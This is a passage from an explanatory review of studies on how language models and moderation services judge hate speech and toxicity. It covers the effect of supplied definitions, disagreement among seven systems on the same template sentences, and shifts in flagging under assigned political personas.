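The models did respond to definitions, including wrong ones. When the researchers gave them a narrow definition from another dataset, which required an attack on a group's identity, the models flagged 7 to 12 percentage points too little text. A broad definition of toxicity in gaming made them flag 13 points too much. Average AUROC was 0.864 with the right definition and 0.849 with the wrong ones, so the definitions mostly changed the threshold for flagging text. The models' average stated confidence stayed between 85% and 91%, so a user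 could not tell from it that the definition was wrong.

*Which definition of hate speech* (Xiong, 2026), a bachelor's thesis, looked more closely at the definition of hate speech that Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 apply by default. Both models identified the targeted group well, but they misinterpreted a criterion about dominance and labelled almost all hostile speech as dominating. A model can therefore reach the usual verdict on a post while misapplying parts of the definition.

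All these models were tuned. Casanova and colleagues say that researchers would need matched base and tuned models to find out which stage of training produces the default definition.

### Seven systems, the same sentences

In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) tested how much moderation systems disagree. They built 958,500 hateful sentences from templates such as "All [group] are [hateful phrase]", and most also included an incitement to exclude or harm the group. Each of 125 groups appeared in the same 7,668 sentences, so any difference in a system's average score between groups came from the group's name.

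They gave the sentences to four chat models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3), to OpenAI's and Mistral's moderation services, and to Perspective. They deliberately gave the chat models no definition of hate speech. The table shows average scores for two of the groups, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| System | "Woke people" | Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral moderation | 0.943 | 0.970 |
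| Mistral Large | 0.739 | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 |
| Perspective | 0.508 | 0.588 |
| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.417 | 0.814 |

OpenAI's moderation service gave the lowest score of all to attacks on "woke people" but the second-highest of those listed to the same attacks on Christians. A single strict or lenient threshold can't explain this difference. The service seems to give more weight to whether the target is a protected group, while Mistral's service scored the two almost the same. Across the systems, average scores had a standard deviation above 0.2 for 98 of the 125 groups.

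The systems don't use the same scale, so their scores exaggerate some differences and hide others. Mistral's service flagged text above about 0.63 and OpenAI's above about 0.40. The chat models' cut-offs varied by group. For sentences with the most severe anti-Black slur, Claude and GPT-4o answered "hate speech" at almost any score.

The systems also disagreed about praise that contains a slur, such as "All [slur] are great people". With anti-Black slurs, Claude's average scores ranged from 0.855 to 0.998, while those of OpenAI's service ranged from 0.018 to 0.142. Either answer is defensible, depending on whether the definition of toxicity covers the word itself or the attitude expressed. Most of the systems rarely flagged praise without slurs as toxic.

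Fasching and Lelkes did not collect human ratings, so they can't say which system comes closest to any group's view, and Mistral Large often refused to score sentences with slurs. The study shows that finished systems apply different standards. It doesn't show that tuning caused the differences, because the systems differ in pretraining and purpose as well as tuning, and none is a base model.

### Assigned political views

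A prompt can also give one model several standards. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli and colleagues asked tuned models to answer a political questionnaire as each of 200,000 invented personas. For each model, they picked 400 of the most extreme personas and had the model classify posts in each role. The table compares economically right-wing, authoritarian personas with left-wing, libertarian ones on 10,000 general posts. The last three columns are calculated from the published figures.

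| Model | Persona | Posts flagged | Recall | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Right, authoritarian | 28.9% | 68.7% | 18% | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Left, libertarian | 31.3% | 72.0% | 20% | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Right, authoritarian | 29.1% | 74.2% | 17% | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Left, libertarian | 32.5% | 79.6% | 19% | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Right, authoritarian | 31.5% | 73.8% | 20% | 1.5 | 0.1 |
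| Llama 3.1 70B | Left, libertarian | 36.7% | 83.5% | 24% | 1.7 | −0.1 |

The left-wing, libertarian personas flagged more posts, mostly because they applied a lower threshold for calling a post toxic. The effect was largest in the biggest model, where the ability to tell toxic posts from non-toxic ones may also have improved slightly.

A general change in threshold can't explain the larger models' results on 688 hateful posts about political groups. Each cell gives the share of posts flagged by left-wing personas, then by right-wing ones.

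| Target | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 32B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 66% / 48% | 54% / 37% | 70% / 51% |
| Communists | 65% / 43% | 51% / 39% | 69% / 55% |
| Conservatives | 56% / 42% | 43% / 51% | 54% / 62% |
| Republicans | 51% / 41% | 45% / 51% | 56% / 68% |

In the smallest model, left-wing personas flagged more hate against every target. In the two larger models, personas on each side were more likely to flag attacks on their own side. Llama's 70-billion-parameter version showed this pattern but its eight-billion-parameter version did not, which suggests that model size affects the result, although two models from one family are weak evidence. All the posts were hateful, so the test can't show whether the personas would treat harmless criticism the same way.

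The personas were deliberately extreme and were applied only through the prompt. All the models were instruction-tuned, so the results don't show whether RLHF makes a model's standard easier or harder to change. Selvaganapathy and Nasim found that personas influenced censored models less than uncensored ones, but those models differed in more than their safety tuning.
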